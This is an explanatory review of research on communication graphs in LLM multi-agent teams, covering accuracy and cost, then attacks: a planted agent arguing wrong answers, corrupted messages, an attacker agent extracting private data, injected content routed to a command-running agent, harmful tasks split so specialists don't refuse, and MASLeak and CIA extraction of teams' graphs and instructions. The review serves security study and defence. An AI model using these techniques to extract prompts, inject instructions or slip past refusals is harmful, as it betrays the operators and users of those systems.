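The best graph also seems to depend on the question. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared a chain of four GPT-4 agents with GPTSwarm, a system with a much more elaborate graph. On high-school biology the two did about equally well, but the chain used about 500 tokens and GPTSwarm about 7,800. On college mathematics GPTSwarm did 8.75% better. GPTSwarm also optimises the agents' prompts, so its graph may not explain all of that improvement.

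Zhang and colleagues' G-Designer chooses the edges with a graph neural network, which represents each node as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. G-Designer first turns each agent's model, role and tools into a vector. It starts from a simple chain and adds a node for the query, linked to every agent. It then calculates the probability of an edge between two agents from their updated vectors and that of the query. A further step makes the graph sparser and keeps it fairly close to the original chain. The team then answers the query, and training raises the probability of graphs that led to correct answers. Training uses only 40 or 80 queries.

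With five GPT-4 agents, G-Designer's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 89.8%, compared with 86.6% for a complete graph and 82.9% for a chain. For a trivial programming task, finding the length of a string, G-Designer kept only two of the five agents. The advertised token saving of up to 95% is an extreme case. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, G-Designer used 8.2 million tokens to answer the questions, 16% fewer than the 9.8 million used by the complete graph.

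Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced AGP, a method that can drop whole agents as well as edges, in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*. To create training examples, they tried many subsets of a pool of agents on each task and kept the two best graphs for each, 460 in total. They then trained a network to predict which agents to keep for a new query and how much weight to give each edge. They report that accuracy rose by 2.58% to 9.84% and token use fell by more than 90%.

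ARG-Designer, the method in *Assemble Your Crew* (2025), builds the communication graph from scratch. It adds one agent at a time and selects which existing agents to link to each new one, so the team size doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. Training starts with dense graphs, which are easier to learn from, and then moves to pruned ones.

### Removing edges and agents

Designed graphs still contain links that the team can do without. The method in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* blocks one edge at a time and compares five runs with the edge to five without it. An edge gets a high score if blocking it lowers accuracy or makes the final answers less consistent. A small network, E2-Explainer, learns from these scores which edges and agents to remove from a new graph.

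Removing a quarter of the edges and a fifth of the agents reduced token use by 20% to 26% for graphs from four designers, including G-Designer and ARG-Designer. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points. These gains are small for the size of the tests. The MMLU test had 153 questions, so the 1.1-point gain there for G-Designer's graphs represents fewer than two additional correct answers.

When all the agents stayed, removing three quarters of the edges from G-Designer's graphs left average accuracy at 90.1%, against 89.6% before, and reduced token use by only 5%. Most of those edges evidently did little for accuracy on these benchmarks. The choice of edges still matters, since removing them at random usually lowered accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. Agents are harder than edges to remove without losing accuracy. Removing two fifths of the agents and a quarter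 of the edges reduced token use by 43%, but accuracy on programming problems fell by 6.5 points.

In the room-painting example, one of four pairs of logged runs, removing the analyst cut token use by 28%, and the team still answered 49. The programmer had read the analyst's solution in the first run, but in the second it got 49 from the query alone.

Agents can also make the same mistake independently. One question asked which pancreatic enzyme's loss would most impair nutrient absorption in cystic fibrosis. In the smaller team, a "mathematician" and a "psychologist" each saw only the question. Both answered lipase, citing its role in digesting fat, but the correct answer was trypsinogen. So even a shared error is weak evidence of copying when the agents are built on the same model.

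Another question asked who would use a "paddy wagon". With a "knowledgeable expert" on the team, the final answer was correct: a police officer. Without the expert, the mathematician took the phrase to mean a wagon for unmilled rice. A "historian" read this and agreed, and the decision agent chose "rice farmer", even though two agents that had seen only the question gave the right answer.

The last example appears to show the opposite. The problem asks how many apps Dave deleted from his phone if he started with 59 files and 15 apps and has 30 files and 12 apps left. In the original run, an analyst confused files with apps and answered 47, and a programmer, an inspector and the decision agent repeated the error. With the programmer removed, the team correctly answered 3.

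The analyst saw only the query in both runs, so removing the programmer cannot have changed its answer from 47 to 3. It happened to sample a better answer the second time. The researchers warn that a single pair of runs does not prove what caused a change. The paddy-wagon example has the same weakness, although the mathematician in that example did read the expert's message in the first run.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

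The benchmarks described so far mostly ask for a short answer to a self-contained question. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams on longer tasks that require tools and several steps. The revised version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 260 combinations of model, task and team type. In an independent team, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three other agents. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.

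The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's relative change from it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

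Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short sequence of dependent steps, in which an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. Teams still split this task among three agents. One researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

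The type of task mattered more than whether a communicating team was centralised or decentralised. Both kinds of team gained a lot on finance and lost a lot on crafting. Averaged over all six benchmarks (the sixth consisted of command-line tasks), the success rate was 46.6% for the single agent, 46.3% for the centralised team, 47.7% for the decentralised team and 37.0% for the independent team. The independent team is a weak control because its aggregator joined the three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Its lower success rate therefore reflects missing checks as well as missing communication.

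Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds at a task about 45% of the time, adding more agents helps little or makes things worse. This fits the model from *PACE*, in which communication harms agents that are already accurate. However, the interaction between single-agent accuracy and the number of agents, which supports the threshold, was no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. The office tasks are also an exception, since decentralised teams did better there than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

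Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets in their comparison as matched, but they allowed a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralised team 27 and the agents under an orchestrator up to 45. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as either kind of communicating team. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the teams' gain on finance, but a smaller total budget cannot explain their losses on crafting.

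### One agent at the same cost

A single agent can also use extra computation, as in *self-consistency*, where one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. The three research groups that tested fixed and designed graphs also tested self-consistency on the same six benchmarks. In the table, the GPT-4 results come from Zhang and colleagues, the GPT-4o results from Shen and colleagues, and the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from the E2-Explainer experiments. Prompts and settings differ between columns, so comparisons are safest within a column.

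| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| One agent, step-by-step reasoning | 83.7 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| One agent, self-consistency | 84.8 | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| Chain | 82.9 | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| Random graph | 84.6 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Complete graph | 86.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| G-Designer | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.6 |

The complete graph is the best of the fixed graphs with GPT-4 and the worst with GPT-4o, so no shape appears to be best in general. With Qwen3-8B, the fixed graphs score almost the same, and none beats self-consistency. ARG-Designer's graphs averaged 88.0% with that model, slightly less than one agent reasoning step by step. G-Designer's lead over self-consistency is 5 to 6 points with the two older models but less than 1 point with Qwen3-8B. A rival who stole the graph to use with Qwen3-8B would therefore gain very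 little accuracy.

Self-consistency should also get the same budget as the team. A debate is expensive because the agents read each other's answers as well as writing their own. For K agents and T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts by one agent, where r is the answer's share of all the tokens in one attempt. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5, and two rounds among five agents cost as much as 20 attempts. The factor K(K − 1) is the number of edges in a complete graph. If each agent read only one other, the cost would fall to 12.5 attempts. In a graph that is already sparse, the first term dominates, which probably explains why removing edges alone saved so little in the E2-Explainer experiments.

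Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this kind of accounting to re-examine nine published studies. On average, teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single agent that answered once, and 4.2 points below single agents that drew several samples or had a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the team showed no advantage over repeated sampling.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that comparing debate only with a single agent can mislead. One agent scored 67.0% on average and five debating agents scored 71.5%, but a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read anything from each other, scored 74.7%. The vote also uses less computation, since it is only the first step of the debate. In these experiments, the gain came from having five answers, and the communication that followed reduced it.

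Experiments on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, gave a similar result. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text its sender read, so a single agent that makes perfect use of the full text loses nothing by working alone. They expect teams to catch up when one agent uses a long text poorly, or when the team gets more computation.

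Better models do not always remove the benefit of a team. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 web research tasks. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in the best team, a difference of three tasks, but Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The teams again had more computation, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the graph. The formula that Kim and colleagues had fitted to older models wrongly predicted that a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised designs would be the best team for all three models. The hybrid scored between 39% and 44%.

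In most of these experiments, every agent sees the same question. Communication then gives agents another chance to think but, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves, no new information about the answer. The graph should matter far more when agents see different records, as in the customer-service team.

Even then, an edge between agents does not ensure that they answer correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents that each held only part of the evidence for a four-way choice. Debating agents did better than a group that did not communicate and used less compute, but worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing. The messages gave the debating agents access to the missing evidence, but they failed to turn it into correct answers.

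## Experiments on structure and the spread of errors and attacks

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a single dissenting answer spread furthest in a complete graph. A faulty or malicious agent can also defend a wrong answer for many rounds, spoil work that others build on, or draw private information out of its teammates. Researchers have tested all three behaviors on teams with different graphs, and the safest graph depends on the kind of harm.

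### One agent that keeps arguing for a wrong answer

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents and told one of them to defend a wrong answer and explain why the others were mistaken. Each agent answered alone in the first round, then read its neighbours' answers and reasons and revised its own in each later round. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and tenth rounds.

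| Graph | Facts (%) | Common sense (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Cycle | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected teams are more vulnerable. The table only partly supports this, because the complete graph has the most edges but still ends with better results than the star on all three tests.

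The attacker's position better explains the results on facts and common sense. The appendix gives the attacker's eigenvector centrality in each graph, which is high for an agent whose neighbours are themselves well connected. The values match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. They also imply that the outer agents of this "star" are linked in a ring, which gives it ten two-way links instead of five. On facts and common sense, final accuracy falls as the attacker's centrality rises, and the only exception is a tie between the cycle and the complete graph. This negative correlation is what one would expect if central attackers do more damage, although Yu and colleagues count it as a failure of the measure. However, the comparison covers only five graphs, and the pattern disappears on maths.

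The other answers an agent reads probably matter too. In both the star and the complete graph, all five honest agents read the attacker directly. In the star, each of them also reads two honest agents, so the attacker supplies a third of the answers it receives. In the complete graph, each also reads four honest agents, so the attacker supplies a fifth.

The attackers did well when the honest agents could not easily check a claim. In one logged run with two attackers, an honest agent at first accepted the statement that energy cannot be created or destroyed. The attackers argued that the statement was misleading because it omitted that energy changes form, and by the fourth round the honest agent called it false.

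### Chains, hierarchies and second routes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems. In the two linear systems, each agent hands its work to the next. In the two flat systems, the agents talk in both directions. The two hierarchical systems combine one-way and two-way links, for example with two debaters and a judge. The researchers made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation.

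Average performance fell by 23.7% in the linear systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 5.5% in the hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion instead gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under the two kinds of fault, and does not explain why these figures differ from the 5.5%. The systems also differ in their roles, prompts and number of agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to an agent at the top that sees several attempts at the same subtask. In one of the linear systems, by contrast, a faulty coder's program goes to a tester that has no other version to compare it with.

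Hierarchical teams did very badly in a later study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which disrupted the messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. Some messages arrived late, incomplete or not at all. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time under these faults, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

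Almost all of that gap came from faults at one step, the handover of evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. When that message went missing, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others, compared with a difference of under 1 point when the fault struck an earlier step. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to a second route by which the evidence still reached the agents that needed it. This probably resolves the conflict with Huang and colleagues' results. A hierarchy can absorb a fault if its top agent hears from several agents doing the same job, but not if that agent depends on a single channel, so knowing only that a team is hierarchical is little help in predicting how well it will tolerate faults.

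A damaged message can also go unnoticed. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) compromised whole teams by altering messages in transit, without controlling any of the original agents.

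### Position in the planner's team

An agent's position in a team affects how much harm it can do. In the four-agent team from earlier, a planner informs two solvers, and both report to a checker. Suppose that each solver independently notices a bad plan half the time. When the two solutions disagree, the checker picks the right one 80% of the time, and when they agree, it accepts them. The table compares this team with a chain that lacks solver 3, where the checker accepts the only solution it receives.

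| Faulty agent | Wrong answers, full team | Wrong answers, without solver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 35% | 50% |
| Solver 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Checker | 100% | 100% |

The planner is further from the final answer than the solvers, which gives other agents a chance to catch its mistakes. But it sends its plan to both solvers, so a bad plan can mislead them both, and the checker then misses the error because their answers agree. This happens in a quarter of runs. If the solvers share a model and always respond to a bad plan in the same way, it happens in half of runs, and the second solver no longer offers any protection against the planner's mistakes.

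Solver 2 is the least dangerous agent in the full team. But in the chain, where it is the only route from the planner to the checker, a fault in solver 2 does as much damage as a fault in the checker.

Huang and colleagues found that a fault did slightly more harm higher up, in an agent that hands out work, than in an agent that carries it out. They compared the two in two programming systems. Accuracy was 22.0% with the fault higher up and 26.8% with it lower down in one system, and 25.3% and 29.3% in the other, a difference of seven or eight problems on a test of 164.

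### Leaks of private data

Distance between agents should matter more for leaks of private information than for errors, because a secret has to travel from the agent that holds it to the agent that wants it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with invented personal details, such as an adoption certificate with names, dates and an identity number. All the agents worked on a harmless question about the same subject, but one was an attacker that asked for information as if the task required it. After at most ten rounds, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the details the attacker's final message contained or gave away.

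With four Llama-3.1-70B agents, the attacker recovered 29.7% of the details in a complete graph and 17.5% in a tree. Much of this difference comes from distance, since every pair of agents in a complete graph is adjacent. The next table sorts Liu and colleagues' results for selected pairs in six-agent teams by the number of steps between the attacker and the agent with the document.

| Steps apart | Share of details recovered | Graphs with such a pair in the results |
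|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–31% | all six |
| 2 | 7–16% | chain, circle, tree, star, star with a ring |
| 3 | 4–6% | chain, circle, tree |
| 4 | 2–5% | chain, tree |
| 5 | 1% | chain |

At a given distance, the shape of the graph has little effect on how much leaks between two agents. Adjacent agents leak about as much in a chain as in a complete graph, and each further step roughly halves the leak. Adding a link that shortens the path between two agents can therefore remove the protection that distance gives. In the plain star, two outer agents communicate only through the hub, and 12.8% of the details leaked between them. When Liu and colleagues added links between neighbouring outer agents, 25.3% leaked between two such neighbours, although that figure varied a lot from run to run.

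Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds. Dates, times and places leaked most, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers almost never did, probably because the model's safety training covers them.

These leaks pass through non-malicious agents, so a developer who checks only for a direct link between the attacker and the agent with the private document would miss the leaks.

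### What an attacker gains from the graph

If position matters this much, an outsider who knows the graph should do better than one who doesn't. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* on three software frameworks, five graph shapes and three models. The outsider had black-box access and could place content where an agent that reads web pages or files would find it. The target was a different agent that could run commands and never dealt with outsiders, so any instruction had to pass through several agents to reach it.

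The attacker first inferred the graph from the team's answers and then used it to plan. In the comparison condition, the attacker had no structural information and spread its content indiscriminately.

| Aim | Success with the inferred graph | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless diversion from the task | 42–78% | mostly 14–24% |
| Harmful action | 40–72% | typically 0–8% |

The gap is large, but it reflects more than the value of knowing the edges. The attacker without a graph also lacked the agents' roles and parts of their instructions, which the other attacker had uncovered in its first step. Liang and colleagues did not test an attacker that knew the roles but not the edges.

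One attacker in the experiments knew the graph but used it naively. In chains, trees and rings, it did about as well as the full method, presumably because there is usually only one sensible route to the target. It did much worse than the full method in stars and meshes, so an attacker needs more than a correct graph when a team offers several routes.

Stars and trees were the most vulnerable to the attack, and chains and meshes the least. Liang and colleagues suggest that a hub passes on an instruction nearly intact, while agents in a long chain or a busy mesh have more chances to reword it or filter it out. The attack worked in 17 of 20 scenarios on two real applications, a research assistant and a trading system. Two of the three failures occurred because the planted content was saved to a file that no agent read again, so the actual graph had an edge into the file but none out of it.

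A company that keeps its graph secret therefore gains some protection, as long as outsiders cannot work the graph out for themselves.

### Density and correction

Links between agents can spread corrections as well as errors. In Yu and colleagues' complete graph, accuracy on maths rose from 87.1% to 89.6% as the honest agents compared their work, then fell to 85.8% as the attacker kept arguing. When the attacker defended social stereotypes, the honest agents rejected nearly all of them in every graph. They also influenced the attacker, whose own share of correct answers rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

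So a dense graph seems to help when agents can recognise the error and to hurt when they can't. Even on maths, the benefit is limited. With five attackers, accuracy in the complete graph was 44.3%, compared with 89.4% with none, and chains held up best at most numbers of attackers.

Sometimes an added error even improved the result. In a two-agent programming system, Huang and colleagues inserted a mistake next to one that was already in the code. The second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a repair, which fixed both. In one of the linear systems, a faulty coder reduced accuracy on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector that checked all messages, brought accuracy back to 75.0%. Because the inspector must see every message, adding it also makes the graph denser.

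Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the trade-off on a film recommender, in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*. They used 100 agents to represent users and between 50 and 200 to represent films. Agents rewrote their memories after each interaction. A quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents were malicious, and the researchers varied how many films each user agent interacted with per turn.

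When that number rose from one to three, the share of honest film agents that had absorbed misinformation rose from 57% to 75%, while the share of honest user agents stayed between 30% and 32%. Across several attacks, more contact made contamination grow faster at first but often did not raise the level at which it settled.

Hu and colleagues attribute part of this to recovery, because an agent with more contacts also meets more honest agents. A simple model shows how that could work. Let x be the share of honest agents currently misled, k the number of contacts per turn and m the share of contacts that are malicious. A malicious contact misleads an agent with probability b, and an honest contact corrects a misled one with probability g. Then, for small probabilities, the change in x per turn is about

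k × [ b m (1 − x) − g (1 − m) x ]

and x settles at bm / (bm + g(1 − m)). The number of contacts k affects how fast the team gets there and drops out of the final level. If a quarter of contacts are malicious and b is three times g, half the honest agents end up misled however many contacts they have. The model leaves out misled agents who mislead others in turn, which may be why the film agents did get worse with more contact.

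The effectiveness of defences also depended on density. A detector that cut off suspected attackers did not help the film agents when users dealt with one film per turn (60% were misled with it, 57% without), but with three films it lowered the share from 75% to 50%, probably because more contact gives a detector more evidence. Attackers trying to reconstruct who had dealt with whom found more of the real edges with three films per turn than with two, but a larger share of the edges they reported were false.

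A team may be able to adjust its compromise over time. In *TopoSHIELD*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the graph as risk develops. They report 58% less toxic output from GPT-4o teams, with more than 90% of tasks still successful.

None of this applies to private data. Honest agents can correct another agent's false belief, but they cannot make an attacker forget an identity number, so extra links add a risk of leaks that cannot be undone.

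### How much depends on the model

Many of these experiments used small or old models. Yu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o-mini, although they report similar behaviour with Llama and Claude models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

With better-protected models, the differences between graphs can become too small to measure easily. In the private-data experiment, GPT-4o teams leaked between 1% and 5% of the details whatever the graph, compared with 7% to 30% for Llama-3.1-70B. The test set had 104 details, so GPT-4o's whole range amounts to about four details. The order of the graphs also did not hold for GPT-4o-mini. With four agents, its complete graph leaked less than its tree. Hu and colleagues also found newer models harder to mislead.

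Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a different threat, in which a user asks an honest team to do something harmful. They compared stars, chains and meshes. Teams of Qwen3-VL agents completed 37% of the harmful tasks in a star and 20% to 21% in a chain or mesh. Teams using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed the most in a mesh, 36%, but the rate in one of the other graphs was within a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 teams completed at most 3% in any graph.

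How agents divided the work could matter more than which agents were connected. With GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. A star in which one executor carried out the central agent's orders step by step completed 3%, and a star that split the work between two specialists completed 38%. Hagag and colleagues explain that a specialist sees only a harmless-looking part of the task, such as a click or a form to fill in, and so has no reason to refuse. An overseer who had recovered only the graph would see a star in both cases.

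Liang and colleagues also found that the choice of model affected their attack more than the graph did. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on damaged messages, the graph mattered more. Switching to a flat graph rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, whereas switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. A better model can resist a bad argument or refuse a harmful request, but it still needs a route through which missing evidence can reach it. The benefit of a second route is therefore more likely to hold for current models than any ranking of graph shapes by how far misinformation spreads.

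## Inferring the graph from final answers alone

An outsider with black-box access sees the output of only one agent, the decision agent. In the planner's team this is the checker's answer, which may contain very little of what the planner and the solvers wrote. Two recent attacks get around this by sending a query that asks the agents to copy their internal work into the final answer, then analysing the copied text. If the agents comply with this unusual request, the attacker sees far more than an ordinary user does.

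### Asking agents whose work they received

*MASLeak* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack meant to copy an entire team through its public interface. The attacker knows only what the team is for, and tries to learn the number of agents, the communication graph, and each agent's instructions and tools.

The design borrows from computer worms, which spread by copying themselves from one machine to the next. To extract something from an agent, the query has to reach that agent through the ones before it, make the agent disclose the information, and keep the disclosed text intact until the final answer. The chance of success is a product:

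P(success) = P(reach) × P(disclose, given reach) × P(survive, given disclosure)

Attacks on single agents affect only the middle term. When Wang and colleagues added a basic way of spreading to four such attacks, the best of them identified a team's agents with an F1 of only 0.16.

MASLeak has the agents report their own links, so it doesn't need the statistical reasoning described earlier. Each agent gives its name and the names of the agents whose outputs it received. The attacker counts the distinct names, places the agents in a line in the order they appear in the answer, and corrects the line using the reported predecessors. Because agents sometimes invent details, the attacker sends several different queries and keeps what the answers agree on.

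The main test used 810 artificial teams of three to six agents, with five graph shapes and four models from 2024. An attack took 8.7 queries on average. Depending on the model, the F1 for identifying the agents was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the average graph similarity was between 0.87 and 0.90. The advertised success rate of 87% for instructions matches the results for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models. Across all four, the stolen instructions had an average similarity of about 0.79 to the originals. That was still enough to build working copies, whose answers were about 93% similar to the originals'. A model acting as judge gave both about the same marks.

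The graph scores are less impressive than they look. Averaged over the four models, graph similarity was 0.95 for chains, 0.89 for trees and random graphs, 0.87 for stars and 0.82 for complete graphs. But an attacker who ignored the reported predecessors and kept the initial line would score about 0.79 on complete graphs of three to six agents, with equal numbers of each size (taking the maximum distance to be the cost of erasing both graphs, as Cheung and colleagues do). Knowing the number of agents therefore accounts for most of the score on complete graphs. In the only comparison that tests guessing, a language model had to imagine the team from its description. It scored 0.43, but it also got the agents wrong most of the time, so this result doesn't show how well someone could guess the edges if they knew the agents.

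Wang and colleagues also attacked ten example teams from CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, and ten teams on Coze, a commercial hosting platform. Graph similarity averaged 0.94 for the CrewAI teams and 0.98 for the Coze teams. The clearest failure was a CrewAI team that writes screenplays, with a similarity of 0.50. The researchers needed to know the true graphs, so they recruited experts to build the Coze teams in the style of popular applications on the platform. Those applications are typically chains of three to six agents, and the order of the agents in a chain determines the whole graph.

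An attack that needs every agent to comply is also fragile. The worst failures occurred mostly because GPT-4o agents refused or weaker models lost the extracted text before the final answer. Adding a warning or similar protection to every agent's prompt lowered graph similarity from 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.72, though protecting only the first agent left it at 0.83 or higher. Xiong and colleagues argue that keyword filters easily defeat any attack that asks agents to identify themselves. When Hu and colleagues adapted MASLeak to their film recommender, they relaxed the instruction for rewriting memories so that the extracted data would not be lost.

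MASLeak covers only fixed graphs without loops. Wang and colleagues exclude teams in which a manager agent decides during the run which agent works next, as in many of the orchestrated teams now in use.

### How CIA turns text into edges

Wu and colleagues presented the Communication Inference Attack (CIA) at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It collects what each agent wrote and infers the edges from similarities between the texts, without asking agents for their names or their links.

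The elicitation query asks every agent to pass on a running record of the work before it, to concentrate on the task, and to explicitly consider whatever it received. The record brings the hidden text into the final answer. The request to consider earlier work makes connected agents' outputs more similar, so CIA is applied to a team whose instructions make its links easier to detect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the query does not disturb normal collaboration because the team's accuracy on its tasks barely changed, but agents can reach the same answers while relying on each other's wording much more than usual.

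The query recovered between 87% and 96% of the agents' outputs, depending on the setting. A worked example in the paper has the same graph as the planner's team. In that example, the record that reaches the last agent lists agent 1, agent 2, agent 1 again, and agent 3. Agent 1 appears twice because agents 2 and 3 each passed on its work. The repetition alone suggests that both had read agent 1 and neither had read the other. CIA deletes the repeats before the analysis, which may discard the most direct evidence of the graph. The paper does not test how many edges the repeats alone would reveal.

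What remains is an ordered list of texts, one for each agent, ending with the decision agent's. The analysis then goes through five steps.

*Embedding.* A small pretrained language model embeds each agent's text as a vector h_i of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Raw similarity between these vectors is a poor guide to edges because of confounding.

*Separating shared content.* Two trainable encoders each produce a new vector from h_i. One is meant to capture what all the agents have in common, and the other what is specific to the agent:

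b_i = E_b(h_i) (shared)
d_i = E_d(h_i) (specific)

Training minimises the following loss, where I is mutual information:

L_bias = −I(b_1; b_2; …; b_n) + sum over agents of I(d_i; b_i)

The first term rewards the shared vectors for having as much as possible in common. The second penalises a specific vector for containing anything that is also in the agent's shared vector. For more than two agents, CIA measures the common information as a total correlation, which adds up what each new vector has in common with all the earlier ones:

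I(b_1; b_2) + I(b_1, b_2; b_3) + … + I(b_1, …, b_(n−1); b_n)

To estimate these quantities, the attacker varies the task M times and collects the outputs. A function φ scores how well two vectors match, and the estimate is the average over the variations p of

φ(x_p, y_p) − log[ (1/M) × sum over q of exp φ(x_p, y_q) ]

The estimate is high when vectors from the same variation match better than vectors from different ones. It cannot exceed log M, so it cannot register a strong dependence from only a few variations. It is also a lower bound on the true information, so pushing it towards zero does not guarantee that the specific vectors are free of shared content. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is difficult to estimate among so many dimensions.

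*Reconstruction.* The encoders could reduce the second term to zero by making every specific vector the same, which would make them useless. A decoder D therefore has to rebuild the original embedding from the two parts:

L_rec = sum over agents of ‖h_i − D(d_i, b_i)‖²

*Weak labels from a teacher.* GPT-5 reads the recovered texts and lists the few edges it is most confident about. Three worked best. CIA treats these as positive examples and draws its negative examples from all the remaining pairs. If s is the similarity between two specific vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, the losses are

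positive pair: −[0.9 log s + 0.1 log(1 − s)]
negative pair: −[0.9 log(1 − s) + 0.1 log s]

These are lowest at s = 0.9 and s = 0.1, rather than at 1 and 0, because some labels will be wrong. In these experiments, many of the negative labels were probably wrong. G-Designer's teams for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, have about eight real edges among ten forward pairs. If the teacher's three edges are all correct, about five of the other seven forward pairs are real edges too.

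Training minimises the sum of all these losses. CIA then reports an edge between two agents if the similarity of their specific vectors is at least 0.5. The edge points from the agent whose text comes earlier in the list to the other agent.

The correction for shared content only partly addresses confounding. It can remove the question, the common model's style and anything else that all the agents share. But the two solvers also resemble each other because both read the plan, and CIA compares agents in pairs without conditioning on what the planner wrote. If the shared vectors also capture the plan, the correction weakens the real edges from the planner along with the false edge between the solvers.

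### Results and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested CIA in twelve settings, combining three automatic methods for designing teams (G-Designer, AGP and ARG-Designer) with four datasets: MMLU, GSM8K, SVAMP (more school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each method built teams for 100 tasks from each dataset. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kind of text and asked for a confidence score for every pair of agents. They also removed or replaced parts of CIA to see which mattered.

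| Method | Average AUC | Range over twelve settings |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 0.87 | 0.76–0.99 |
| CIA without the teacher's labels | 0.80 | 0.71–0.90 |
| CIA with one encoder, shared part subtracted | 0.75 | 0.65–0.87 |
| CIA without the correction for shared content | 0.56 | 0.51–0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.40–0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.44–0.70 |

Without the correction for shared content, CIA performs little better than chance even with the teacher's labels, and its false positive rate at least doubles. Two small open models, which also served as baselines, mostly scored around chance or below.

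The paper gives two different AUCs for AGP's HumanEval teams, 0.81 in the main results and 0.748 in all three comparisons with modified versions. Using the lower figure would reduce the average only from 0.87 to 0.86, but it would contradict the statement that AUC exceeds 0.75 in every setting.

The researchers chose the number of teacher edges and the learning rate by testing on G-Designer's teams, whose graphs they knew. An outsider would have to choose these settings using other teams, and they might not carry over.

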